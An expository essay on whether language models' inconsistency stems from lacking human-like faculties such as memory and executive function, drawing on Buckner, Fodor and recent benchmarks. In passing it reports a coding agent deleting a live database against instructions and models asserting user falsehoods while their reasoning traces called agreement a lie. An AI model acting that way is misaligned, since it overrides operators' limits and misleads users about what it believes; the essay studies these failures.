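# Human-like cognitive architectures for language models, and whether their absence explains inconsistency

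## The proposal, and how language models and agents work

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. Language models now write software and solve competition mathematics, but the same model may change its answer when a question is reworded or when a user objects. Some philosophers and AI researchers attribute this inconsistency to the lack of a cognitive architecture, which is a fixed arrangement of mental faculties, such as memory, attention and planning, and the rules by which they interact. On this view, people are consistent because their faculties work together, and language models would become consistent if engineers gave them the same kinds of faculties.

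*The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, a draft essay by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, gives two examples of inconsistency in language models. In the first, a user insults a chatbot and gets an angry reply. If the insult is deleted from the prompt, the anger disappears, and if the angry emoji is replaced with a happy one, the chatbot carries on as if it had enjoyed a joke. In the second, a user keeps telling a model that it has an issue wrong, and the model swings between firm endorsements of incompatible opinions for as long as the user continues. Buckner thinks it unlikely that any individual human would ever produce such a combination.

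### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this as

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. Nearly all current models are transformers, layered networks that update the internal representation of each token with information from other tokens, weighted by relevance. Engineers call this operation attention, and "Attention and planning" discusses how much it has in common with human attention.

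The picking is usually random. The network gives each candidate token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T, the temperature, is a number that the operator sets. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are the only candidates and have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31, and as T approaches zero the program picks "yes" every time. At ordinary settings, then, the same question can get opposite answers from the same unchanged network. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, warn that repeated runs of one task can give "wildly different results", particularly when the task has many steps. If two runs make the same choice at each step with probability 0.98, they stay together through fifty steps only about 36 percent of the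 time.

Some inconsistency therefore comes from the temperature setting, and explaining it doesn't require a theory of faculties. But a low temperature does not stop a model from answering two wordings of one question differently, because each wording produces its own set of probabilities.

The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time. Training fixes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and a conversation ordinarily doesn't change them. Wheeler and Jeunen (2025) conclude in *Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* that each call to the model is independent of the last, and that earlier exchanges affect its response only if the prompt includes them. In their example, a customer-service model has no record of a customer's repeated complaints about late deliveries unless the customer mentions them again or the software adds them to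 the prompt.

The anger vanishes because, once the insult is removed, the model receives the input it would have received if nobody had insulted it, and no trace of the insult exists anywhere else. A person would have a memory of the insult and perhaps a raised pulse, and nobody else could edit either. But the vanishing anger is weak evidence of inconsistency, since a person who lost every trace of an insult would presumably be calm too. The wavering example is better evidence because the model's earlier answers are still in the context window when it contradicts them, so the loss of the record can't explain the contradiction.

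Language models are trained in two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text and code, often trillions of words. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Posttraining adapts it, first with examples of prompts and good responses, and then with responses that people have ranked, so that the model favours the sort of answer people prefer. The most advanced models are also trained to write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer.

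### From model to agent

An agent is a language model run in a loop, with tools, instructions and often stored notes, so that it can act over many steps. Software called the scaffold runs the loop. It assembles a prompt from the goal, the instructions, a list of available tools and any saved notes. If the model's reply has the form of a tool call, such as a web search or a command to run a program, the scaffold executes the call and appends the result. It then calls the model again, and repeats this until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the loop reaches a limit. Long tasks outgrow the context window, so the scaffold must also cut old text, summarise it or save it to a file. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which applies principles from older work on cognitive architecture to the design of such systems, describes the language model as their core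 computation unit for reasoning, planning and acting.

Buckner describes an early case, Google's robot controller Inner Monologue. A user asks the robot to move all the blocks into mismatching bowls. One component writes a description of the scene into the prompt, the language model writes a goal and a next step, the robot acts, and another component records whether the step succeeded. When the researchers made one block too heavy to lift and told the system why the step had failed, the model proposed finding a lighter block.

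Whether to assess the added parts along with the language model is partly a matter of choice. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, since companies often keep its inner workings secret and the parts may be hard to separate cleanly. They accept the awkward result that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The choice also affects which faculties count as missing, since an agent with a file of notes may have a memory that its language model lacks.

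### Buckner's diagnosis

Language models, in Buckner's view, know both too much and too little to be agents. They know too much because they model the writing of an entire society. He calls them "agent smoothies", blended from tens of millions of documents whose authors had different perspectives and different background knowledge. (The blend might explain incompatible opinions by itself, with no faculty missing, a rival that "Other explanations of systematic failure" takes up.)

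Pure language models lack most of what guided the word choices of the people who wrote their training text. Buckner writes that they have no autobiographical memories that carry over between sessions, no lasting desires or goals, no stable senses to give them a single perspective on the world, and no emotional reactions in a body. They also lack an imagination-like workspace for reasoning about unfamiliar possibilities, and the executive function that would stabilise a plan of many steps. A model can imitate all of these where they show in its training text, but he argues that the imitation lasts only while the prompt makes the consistent reply the most probable one. If the prompt changes, a reply that contradicts the first may become just as probable.

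What is missing, on this account, is a small number of semi-independent modules that play the parts of the traditional faculties, an idea that Buckner finds in empiricist philosophers from Aristotle onward. He links particular absences to particular failures:

| Missing part | Failures Buckner links to it |
|---|---|
| Memory | Unstable identity; judgments that shift over time; goals lost in long conversations |
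| Imagination | Poor reasoning and planning about novel situations |
| Attention | Inefficient learning; drifting away from a problem |
| Executive function | Plans of many steps that fall apart; long-term inconsistency |
| Senses and other input beyond text | Weak grounded knowledge of the world |

Buckner pairs inconsistency over time with both memory and executive function, so his pairings do not settle which one's absence explains it. He lists reflection among the traditional faculties but does not pair it with a failure of its own, although a model that cannot monitor its own thinking seems an obvious candidate for wavering. The systems he discusses in most detail are about planning. One is I2A, a DeepMind program from 2017 that learned to generate future frames of the puzzle game Sokoban and used them to choose its moves. Succeeding at Sokoban is quite different from keeping an opinion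 under pressure. In the finished architecture, the language model would serve only as inner speech, which coordinates the other modules.

Wheeler and Jeunen, of the company Aampe, make a similar recommendation based on a different argument. They compare language models to procedural memory, the kind that makes piano playing automatic with practice. They would add one module for structured knowledge and another that associates actions with outcomes, and use the language model only to put the results into words. They present the modules as practical engineering and say they are not trying to copy the brain.

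Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has named many of the same gaps without saying that one causes another. In an interview with Big Technology he listed reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory as missing, and added that models are "also not consistent across the board". Digital Watch's *DeepMind chief outlines limits of current AGI systems* likewise reports continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as three separate limits. When Big Technology later asked him about scaffolding, he said that one or two more big breakthroughs might be necessary, such as continual learning, better memory and better long-term planning. By inconsistency Hassabis means that models excel at hard tasks but blunder on easy ones, not that they contradict themselves. His list still raises a difficulty for Buckner, because if inconsistency is a separate problem, it could remain after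 engineers add memory and planning.

### How far the description still fits

Buckner says the description fits pure language models such as GPT-3 and BERT, "though perhaps not more recent modifications of them". By pure he means transformers trained entirely to predict missing text. Companies have since made their chatbots more consistent by adding system prompts, which are default instructions hidden from the user, and by lengthening context windows. He suspects that these measures only work around the underlying problem. He is more hopeful about systems that add whole modules, or a scratchpad that serves as working memory.

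Tests on models from 2026 support part of the wavering example. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions with reasoning switched off, then pressed a wrong answer or a one-sided opinion on them for three more turns. The models gave way on plain facts in only 1.3 percent of conversations. They gave way in 29.7 percent on logic puzzles where refuting the wrong answer meant combining many clues, and in 77.0 percent on personal choices, where no answer is correct and no trained rule discourages agreeing. Much of the yielding on the hard puzzles came from models that could not solve them. Models conceded in 35.5 percent of conversations when they could not solve the puzzle, compared with 3.5 percent when they could. Two of the models were tested again with maximum reasoning, and neither conceded on any of the puzzles.

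The models swung back and forth less often than Buckner's example suggests. They endorsed the answer they were pushed toward at some point in 16.5 percent of conversations and at the end in 13.2 percent, so they conceded and then dropped the concession in only about 3 percent. However, the conversations were four turns long, which left little room for repeated changes.

Models do much worse in longer conversations. In Tang, Wei and colleagues' *SPINE* (2026), a second language model played a stubborn, mistaken user who adapted each objection to the last reply, for up to 25 turns. On questions that rested on a false assumption, the four commercial models had asserted the falsehood in 25 to 51 percent of cases by turn five and in 65 to 97 percent by turn 25. Each figure includes a few percent of cases in which the model missed the error from the start. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly maintained until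 turn twelve that traffic lights sense metal in cars, then agreed that they weigh the cars, while calling agreement a lie in its reasoning trace. Among models with readable traces, the correct position was still in the trace in 50 to 89 percent of the collapses that Tang and colleagues analysed. The benchmark stops at the first collapse, so it cannot show whether a model would have returned to the correct position.

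How often a model changes its answer also depends heavily on the model and the form of the objection. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented counterarguments to seven frontier models that had answered questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, and found that they changed their answers at rates from 17.5 to 97.3 percent. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 controlled replays on eleven models. The models' ranking under objections that asserted the opposite verdict was almost unrelated to their ranking under objections that merely challenged the answer. Huang and Zhang add that a changed answer need not be a failure. One model worked the problem out again and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without any written work.

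This unevenness is hard to explain by a missing general faculty. Yang and colleagues gave their models no system prompt or scaffold, so the same models, lacking the same things, held to their answers on facts but gave way on choices. A defender of Buckner could reply that training stabilizes factual answers, but only lasting preferences and goals could stabilize choices, and Buckner lists those among the things models lack. The effect of reasoning can also be read two ways. The models stopped conceding without any new module, but a reasoning trace serves some of the same functions as the scratchpad that Buckner counts as an addition.

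### The argument in premises

In its strong form the faculty proposal runs as follows:

1. People are consistent where language models are not: their answers and actions agree better across repeats, rewordings, related questions and time.
2. General faculties, organised as modules, produce this consistency in people.
3. Language models lack such faculties.
4. This lack, and not something else, explains the inconsistency of language models.

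Conclusion: adding the missing faculties as modules would close the gap.

Buckner claims only that many of the failures result from the lack of a full architecture, and that a memory module could improve consistency. But the case for building human-like modules to cure inconsistency depends on something close to the strong form of the claim.

Premise 1 compares language models with people, so a model's failures alone cannot establish it. The section "What consistency means and how far language models fall short" tests this premise. "What a faculty is, what a module is, and what an architecture adds" defines the terms in premise 2, and "Whether faculties are what makes people consistent" tests that premise against evidence from psychology.

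Premise 3 may mean either that models cannot do what a faculty does, or that they have no distinct part that does it. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties, including memory, attention, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, but they define each by what a system can accomplish and take no position on the mechanism. *A Definition of AGI* also scores models by ability, using batteries of tests designed for people, and finds a "jagged" profile with a critical deficit in long-term memory storage. A low score on such tests supports the first reading but is little evidence for or against the second, since a system might remember well without a memory module, or have one that works badly.

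The way models are trained doesn't settle the matter either. Pretraining minimises a model's errors in predicting tokens. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding from this that predicting tokens is all the model does, an inference they call the redescription fallacy. A network might acquire something like a faculty because doing so helps it predict tokens. Premise 3 therefore has to be tested with evidence from trained models, which is covered in "Modules that form inside language models without being designed", "Memory", "Attention and planning" and "Metacognition". Premise 4 is tested in "Other explanations of systematic failure".

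Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion could still be false, because it also assumes that the added parts would do in an agent what faculties do in a person. Someone who cannot play the piano because they are missing a hand may still be unable to play with a prosthesis. Similarly, a memory store can return the wrong entry, or the model can ignore the right one. "Whether adding components makes agents consistent" examines what happens when engineers add such parts.

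In 2022, before chatbots were widespread, Cameron Buckner predicted in an interview on the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 142 Cameron Buckner*) that builders who combined more and more semi-independent modules would "face more control problems and coordination problems". For instance, memory might conflict with imagination, or several things might compete for attention at once. Asked how hard this coordination would be, he said that it might turn out to be one more problem for reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward, but that he did not know.

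## What consistency means and how far language models fall short

A language model is consistent to the extent that its answers and actions agree with one another. They can conflict in at least five ways, and a model that avoids one may still be prone to another.

The simplest kind of consistency is giving the same answer each time to the same question. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times under the same policy, approving it three times and denying it twice.

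Consistency under rewording means the answer doesn't depend on how a user phrases the question. In another of their examples, a travel agent books the right flight when a user asks to leave on "Friday morning", but searches for the wrong date when a colleague writes "Friday AM".

Logical consistency means that a model's answers to different questions don't contradict one another. If a model says that a train leaves at 9:00 and takes 40 minutes, it should not also say that the train arrives at 9:30. Nor should it give rain and wind together a higher probability than rain.

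Consistency across sessions is agreement between conversations held at different times. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, give the example of a medical assistant whose advice on how urgently a patient needs care changes between sessions although the symptoms are the same. For a language model without stored notes, consistency across sessions is the same as consistency when a question is repeated. The two differ when an agent keeps a memory, or when a user expects the model to stand by what it said last week.

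Steadiness of purpose means keeping to a goal, and to the limits set on it, throughout a long task or conversation. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding agent from Replit that deleted a live database even though its instructions forbade it. They also mention Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in early 2023 drifted during long conversations into declaring its love for users or arguing with them. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length.

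Some variation is desirable. A brainstorming tool is not much use if it produces the same ideas every time, and a model should change its answer when given a good argument for doing so.

### Consistency and accuracy

A model can be consistently wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that grade essays, found that the cheaper models gave highly repeatable scores at temperature zero. The dependability of a single grading was between 0.90 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect. But the best model's error was smaller than the typical gap between two trained human raters on only one of four sets of essays. A higher temperature made the scores more scattered but hardly changed how severe each model was on average.

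An accuracy figure also doesn't show how a system's failures are distributed. Suppose two systems are each right 90 percent of the time. The first has a 0.9 chance of success on every task, independently on each try, so it gets all of eight tries right on about 43 percent of tasks (0.9⁸). The second always solves the same 90 percent of tasks and never solves the rest, so it gets all eight tries right on 90 percent of tasks. The second system's owner can find out which tasks it fails and give those to someone else, which isn't possible with the first system because it can fail on any task.

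The measure pass^k (read "pass hat k") captures this difference. It is the probability that a system succeeds on all of k tries at a task, averaged over the tasks. It falls as k grows, whereas an older measure, pass@k, rises because it gives the probability of at least one success in k tries. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench*, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. The best agents at the time, such as those running on GPT-4o, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and their pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25 percent.

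To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, count the c successes, and compute the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If a model succeeds on five of six runs, there are 15 ways to choose four runs and 5 of them avoid the failure. Its pass^4 on that task is therefore 1/3, although its pass@4 is 1 and its accuracy is 83 percent.

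Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency separately from accuracy. For a task with success rate p, they compute (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They then average this over all tasks. An agent that always fails every task gets a perfect score, so they report accuracy as well.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide error in a similar way. Suppose that a model has to estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. If it answers 90 every time, its error is all bias, the same mistake on each try. If it answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half, its average answer is correct and its error is all variance, or scatter between tries. The average squared error is 100 in both cases. In general,

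error = bias² + variance.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply this to language models. They ask a fixed model the same question at least 30 times in most of their experiments, and define error-incoherence as the share of the total error that is due to variance:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error,

with both sums taken over the questions. A value of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means that its mistakes are pure scatter. For multiple-choice questions they use a version of the formula that compares probabilities instead of squared distances, and they report that other versions give similar results.

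The two systems that are right 90 percent of the time come out very differently on these measures. (For the last row, a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The erratic system averages 0.9 on each task, so its squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.)

| Measure | Succeeds with probability 0.9 on every task | Always solves 90% of tasks, never the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
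| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |
| Share of error due to variance | 0.9 | 0 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The share of error due to variance was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median amount of reasoning. Answers with more reasoning were about as accurate as those with less, but their errors were clearly more scattered.

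When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning makes models erratic. A long answer may simply be a sign that an attempt has gone wrong, but Hägele and colleagues did not investigate the mechanism.

Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, the larger ones were more accurate on both easy and hard questions. The share of their error due to variance fell with size on easy questions, but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Where the share rose, bias and variance both fell with size, but bias fell faster, so variance made up more of the smaller remaining error.

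Averaging reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. An agent can seldom use averaging for its actions, because an action such as deleting a file can't be repeated and averaged.

### Simple questions, asked repeatedly

The most recent large measurement is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test by researchers at Google. The researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or details of the picture. Some variants have a different answer from the original, so a family tests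 a little more than rewording. Each model answered every question six times, with no tools and no system prompt. The main score is the probability that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, which requires sixteen correct answers.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86 percent on the family score. Some drop is inevitable because a model has to be right sixteen times to pass a family. A model with an independent 97 percent chance on each try would pass only 61 percent of families. The real models did much better because a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again.

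The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is an extreme case. It scored 97.8 percent on one try and 97.5 percent when it had to answer the same question correctly four times, so it is almost perfectly consistent when a question is repeated. Its family score of 92.4 percent comes from a few questions that it almost never gets right. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries and half from questions that it sometimes got right. A low family score therefore reflects both bias and variance.

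Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of the underlying capability, since the models solve nearly every family at least once. This standard is lenient, because one correct answer in sixteen meets it. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the capacity itself, from performance, what a system does on a given occasion. Millière and Buckner point out that a failure may have causes unrelated to the capacity under test, and that a success may rest on superficial cues. A model that solves three variants and fails the fourth on every try could therefore either have the capacity or lack it.

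The pattern of failures counts against the idea that whole skills are missing. Among the top twelve models, in 61 to 85 percent of the families with any failure, the model failed exactly one question and got the other three right on all six tries. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. That question produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three together produced 11. "Other explanations of systematic failure" considers why models might share such weak spots.

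Of the wrong answers, 73 percent were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. More reasoning helped little with these errors. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort, its family score on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent, but its score on vision tasks fell only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent.

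These figures don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They also don't show that people are more consistent. Four people answered each original question once, without tools, and were right 91 percent of the time, which is below the best models' accuracy on a single try. A person who slipped that often, independently on each try, would get sixteen answers right in a row only about 21 percent of the time. Real slips are probably not independent, and Kelly and colleagues did not test anyone repeatedly or on the variants, so nobody knows the human family score. Premise 1 of the faculty proposal needs that kind of comparison between people and models.

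Whatever the human score is, the models' scores are rising quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7 percent on families, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9 points higher.

### Agents on longer tasks

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University found slower progress among agents. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. (The original airline set had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24.) Each agent attempted every task five times, and the researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some tools fail.

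The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, which should have made the runs identical. The outputs still varied because computers round numbers at each step of a calculation, and the order of the steps can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. A tiny difference in rounding can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the texts diverge from there.

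Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on it. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task and so more ways for its runs to differ. An overall reliability score, which combines consistency with robustness and with how well agents judged their own chances of success, rose only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. (The section "Metacognition" deals with such self-assessments.)

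The agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but rewording the instructions caused pronounced drops for several models on GAIA. It did little harm on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline request allows only a few valid sequences of actions however the customer phrases it, whereas on the open web a slightly different reading can start a completely different search.

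The agents also chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders, which Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". They regard this as a sign of limited planning, which would fit the faculty proposal, though they accept that varied routes can be an advantage. An agent that sometimes writes its tests before its code and sometimes afterwards may still be planning well. The study used only two sets of tasks, with one scaffold for each, and another scaffold might produce different results.

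Lee and Park tested whether models reverse their own earlier decisions. They gave 26 models decision problems about student life, written in Korean, and then put each model's previous answer back into the prompt. Models reversed their decisions at rates ranging from 1 to 85 percent. Lee and Park then tried a prompt that made the model sort its information into facts, assumptions and evaluative signals before deciding, and carry the sorted list forward. Among newer models, this reduced reversals from 38.5 to 6.9 percent. They do not claim that the decisions were better, and the scenarios were narrow, but the result shows that changing the prompt alone can remove much of one kind of inconsistency.

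Logical consistency has had less attention in these recent studies. The Decoder's *Inconsistent and illogical* describes an early University College London study that gave GPT-4 and six other models puzzles psychologists had designed to reveal biases in human thinking. The models often broke rules of logic and probability, and sometimes gave a correct explanation followed by a wrong conclusion. Today's models are far better at such puzzles, but *Humanity's First Exam* reports a similar error. In 42 of the 132 cases where a model failed a simple procedure on text, it worked through the steps correctly and then gave a different final answer. The smallest models accounted for 111 of the 132 cases.

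### Unstable answers and belief

Inconsistency also bears on whether language models have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that models represent the world internally, but consider instability perhaps the most serious threat to the further claim that they have beliefs and desires.

The threat is clearest under interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain its behaviour. Suppose Anna believes the shop closes at six. We can then predict that she will say so however we phrase the question, and that she will hurry if she needs milk at 5:45. If a model says six when asked one way and eight when asked another, we can predict very little by attributing either belief to it.

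A rival theory, representationalism, takes a belief to be an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. This makes it easier to argue that models have beliefs, since researchers can look inside them for such states. But a state that guides a model's answer to one wording of a question but not to another doesn't seem to play the right part either.

One of Goldstein and Levinstein's two replies is that each session with a model may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Disagreement between sessions would then be no more inconsistent than disagreement between two people. This reply does not cover a model that reverses itself within a single conversation, as models did in the long arguments that Tang and colleagues staged.

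The other reply is that the instability is only on the surface. A model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursue it by saying things it doesn't believe. Tang and colleagues' results partly support this, because the correct position often remained in the reasoning trace while the model agreed with the user's mistake. If this reply is right, such a model has beliefs but is insincere, and a better memory would not obviously help.

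*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes a more permissive view. It argues that our ordinary practice of attributing beliefs to language models gives us some reason to accept that they have them, as long as we understand belief in an undemanding way and remain open to contrary evidence. Instability is an obvious candidate for such evidence, but its strength depends on the subject. A model behaves much like a believer if it gives the same correct answer to a factual question nearly every time and rarely abandons it under pressure. It is harder to credit a model with a preference if it usually gives up its choice when a user argues for the alternative, as the models that Yang and colleagues tested did.

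### Which inconsistencies the faculty proposal should explain

The lack of human-like cognitive faculties explains inconsistency least well when the same prompt is run repeatedly, because random sampling and rounding cause much of the variation between runs. A memory that stored the first answer would make later answers agree with it, but if that answer was wrong, the memory would only replace random variation with a consistent error.

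Buckner's proposal fits some failures under rewording better than others. He argues that a model imitates a stable character only while the prompt favours it, so his account should cover opinions and preferences that change with the wording. It fits the visual errors that dominate *Humanity's First Exam* less well. Buckner lists senses among the missing parts, but these models already accept images and misinterpret them. Logical consistency fits the proposal better, because someone who checks their answers against one another seems to be using reflection or executive control.

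The proposal applies most directly to consistency across sessions and steadiness of purpose, which Buckner connects with memory and executive function. Hägele and colleagues observe that variance usually builds up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it, and executive control might do this. Engineers could therefore test the proposal by adding an executive control component to agents and measuring whether they drift less over long tasks.

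Single questions cannot reveal this kind of drift. The customer-service conversations in Rabanser and colleagues' study are a better test, because the agents had to follow rules such as verifying a customer's identity and refunding the correct amount. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones. All of them ran in the same kind of scaffold, so the improvement came from the models rather than from any added module. These conversations are still far shorter than the tasks that agents now take on.

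## What a faculty is, what a module is, and what an architecture adds

To test the faculty proposal, we need to know what would count as having a faculty. People can play chess, balance an account and book flights, but nobody supposes the mind has a separate faculty for each. Philosophers usually reserve the word for basic capacities, which are not learned and do not result from other capacities working together. Descartes, for instance, denied that there is a faculty of judgment because he thought the will and the intellect produce judgments together.

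According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, "faculty" can mean either a capacity, such as being able to remember, or the structure that makes that capacity possible. The two readings of premise 3 differ in the same way. The faculty proposal needs the structural sense, because an engineer who adds a module to an agent adds a structure.

### Horizontal and vertical faculties

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor distinguished two ways of dividing up the mind. A horizontal faculty works the same way on any subject. If judgment is horizontal, the same mechanism distinguishes weight from mass and torts from misdemeanours. Fodor's example of a horizontal memory comes from Plato, who compared memory to an aviary. A person keeps all their knowledge in it, whatever the subject, and reaches in to catch the piece they want.

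A vertical faculty deals with a single subject, such as faces or grammar. Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, thought all faculties were vertical. He believed there was no such thing as memory in general. In his view, a musician's memory for tunes is part of their musical ability and has nothing to do with their memory for geometry.

Gall's main argument against a single memory was that it would be equally good at everything, so anyone who learned music easily would learn geometry easily too. Fodor replies that one faculty can be strong in one use and weak in another, depending on which other faculties it works with. For example, top chess players remember the positions of chess pieces better than they remember other things, but only when the arrangement of the pieces makes sense. They seem to be using ordinary memory, helped by their understanding of how the pieces could have got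 there, rather than a special memory for chess.

A defender of the faculty proposal could borrow this reply to explain why models stick to their answers on facts but back down on choices. However, almost any pattern of strengths and weaknesses would fit some mixture of faculties, so the defender has to say in advance which mixture each task requires.

### Fodor's modules

Fodor used the word "module" for a kind of vertical faculty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) describes his nine marks. A module handles one kind of input, starts automatically, works fast and gives fairly simple outputs. It cannot draw on information held elsewhere in the mind, and the rest of the mind cannot observe its intermediate steps. It has a fixed place in the brain, fails in characteristic ways when damaged, and develops on a characteristic schedule. A system counts as a module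 if it has most of these marks to a considerable degree.

The two most important marks of a module are domain specificity, which limits the input it accepts, and encapsulation, which limits the information it can use to process that input. A face recogniser that could use everything its owner knew would be domain-specific but not encapsulated.

The standard example of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. The lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the visual system apparently cannot use the measurement. Hearing may be less encapsulated. When a cough replaces the first sound of a word, listeners hear "wheel" in "The *eel is on the axle" and "peel" in "The *eel is on the orange". They seem to use the meaning of the whole sentence to fill the gap.

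Strict modules would be a poor way to make anyone consistent. A person looking at the Müller-Lyer lines sees them as unequal while believing them equal, and encapsulation keeps the conflict going. To keep opinions consistent, a mind has to compare each one with anything else it knows that might bear on it. Fodor thought that only the systems for perception and language were modular, and that the systems that settle beliefs and plan actions were not. Premise 2 of the faculty proposal, which says that general faculties are organised as modules, would therefore be close to a contradiction in his sense of "module".

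Other writers use "module" more loosely. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that the whole mind, including the parts that reason and plan, consists of modules, a view known as massive modularity. He adds that this would not be remotely plausible if "module" had Fodor's meaning. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, evolutionary psychologists who share this view define a module by the function it evolved to perform. Such a module need not be encapsulated or automatic.

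### Buckner's domain-general modular architecture

Buckner's diagnosis of language models rests on a general theory that he calls the domain-general modular architecture, or DoGMA, in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023). The theory rules out innate ideas, so all abstract knowledge has to come from experience, through general faculties that may themselves be innate. For example, Buckner allows an inborn memory that can store any experience, but not an inborn fly detector that only triggers a flick of the tongue, because the detector would be domain-specific.

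Buckner finds this position in Locke and Hume. When Locke called the infant mind blank paper, he meant that it had no ideas yet, but he assumed it could already remember and compare. Buckner restates their view as the principle that the mind's simple concepts first arise from "systematic, domain-general transformations of sensory impressions".

According to the theory, engineers should build several semi-independent neural networks, each with its own kind of wiring or learning rule. Each network would serve as a faculty, such as perception, memory, imagination, attention, reflection or empathy. These examples do not include executive function, which Buckner's essay on chatbots connects with long-term inconsistency. A module in this sense has a distinctive operation and a fixed architecture, and shares more information internally than with other modules. It does not have to be domain-specific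 or strictly encapsulated. It also does not need its own brain region, since two faculties might share many components. Buckner considers his use of "module" closest to Carruthers's, although Carruthers emphasises domain specificity.

The theory has rivals on both sides. Nativists want to build in more knowledge. One of them, the psychologist Gary Marcus, describes cognition as

cognition = f(a, r, k, e),

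where a stands for algorithms, r for the formats in which the mind represents things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. Marcus says that an empiricist sets k and r to zero, keeps a to a minimum and leaves the rest to experience. Buckner rejects this as a description of empiricism. He does not put his own theory into the formula, but it would presumably keep k at zero while allowing a good deal more in a.

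Marcus and Buckner disagree about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program whose makers said it had learned the board game Go from a blank slate. Marcus objected that it relied on a built-in procedure for searching through possible moves. Buckner replies that an empiricist can accept such a procedure if it works equally well in many other domains, though he is more suspicious of network settings that programmers adjusted for Go. Marcus recommends a hybrid of neural networks and hand-written symbolic rules.

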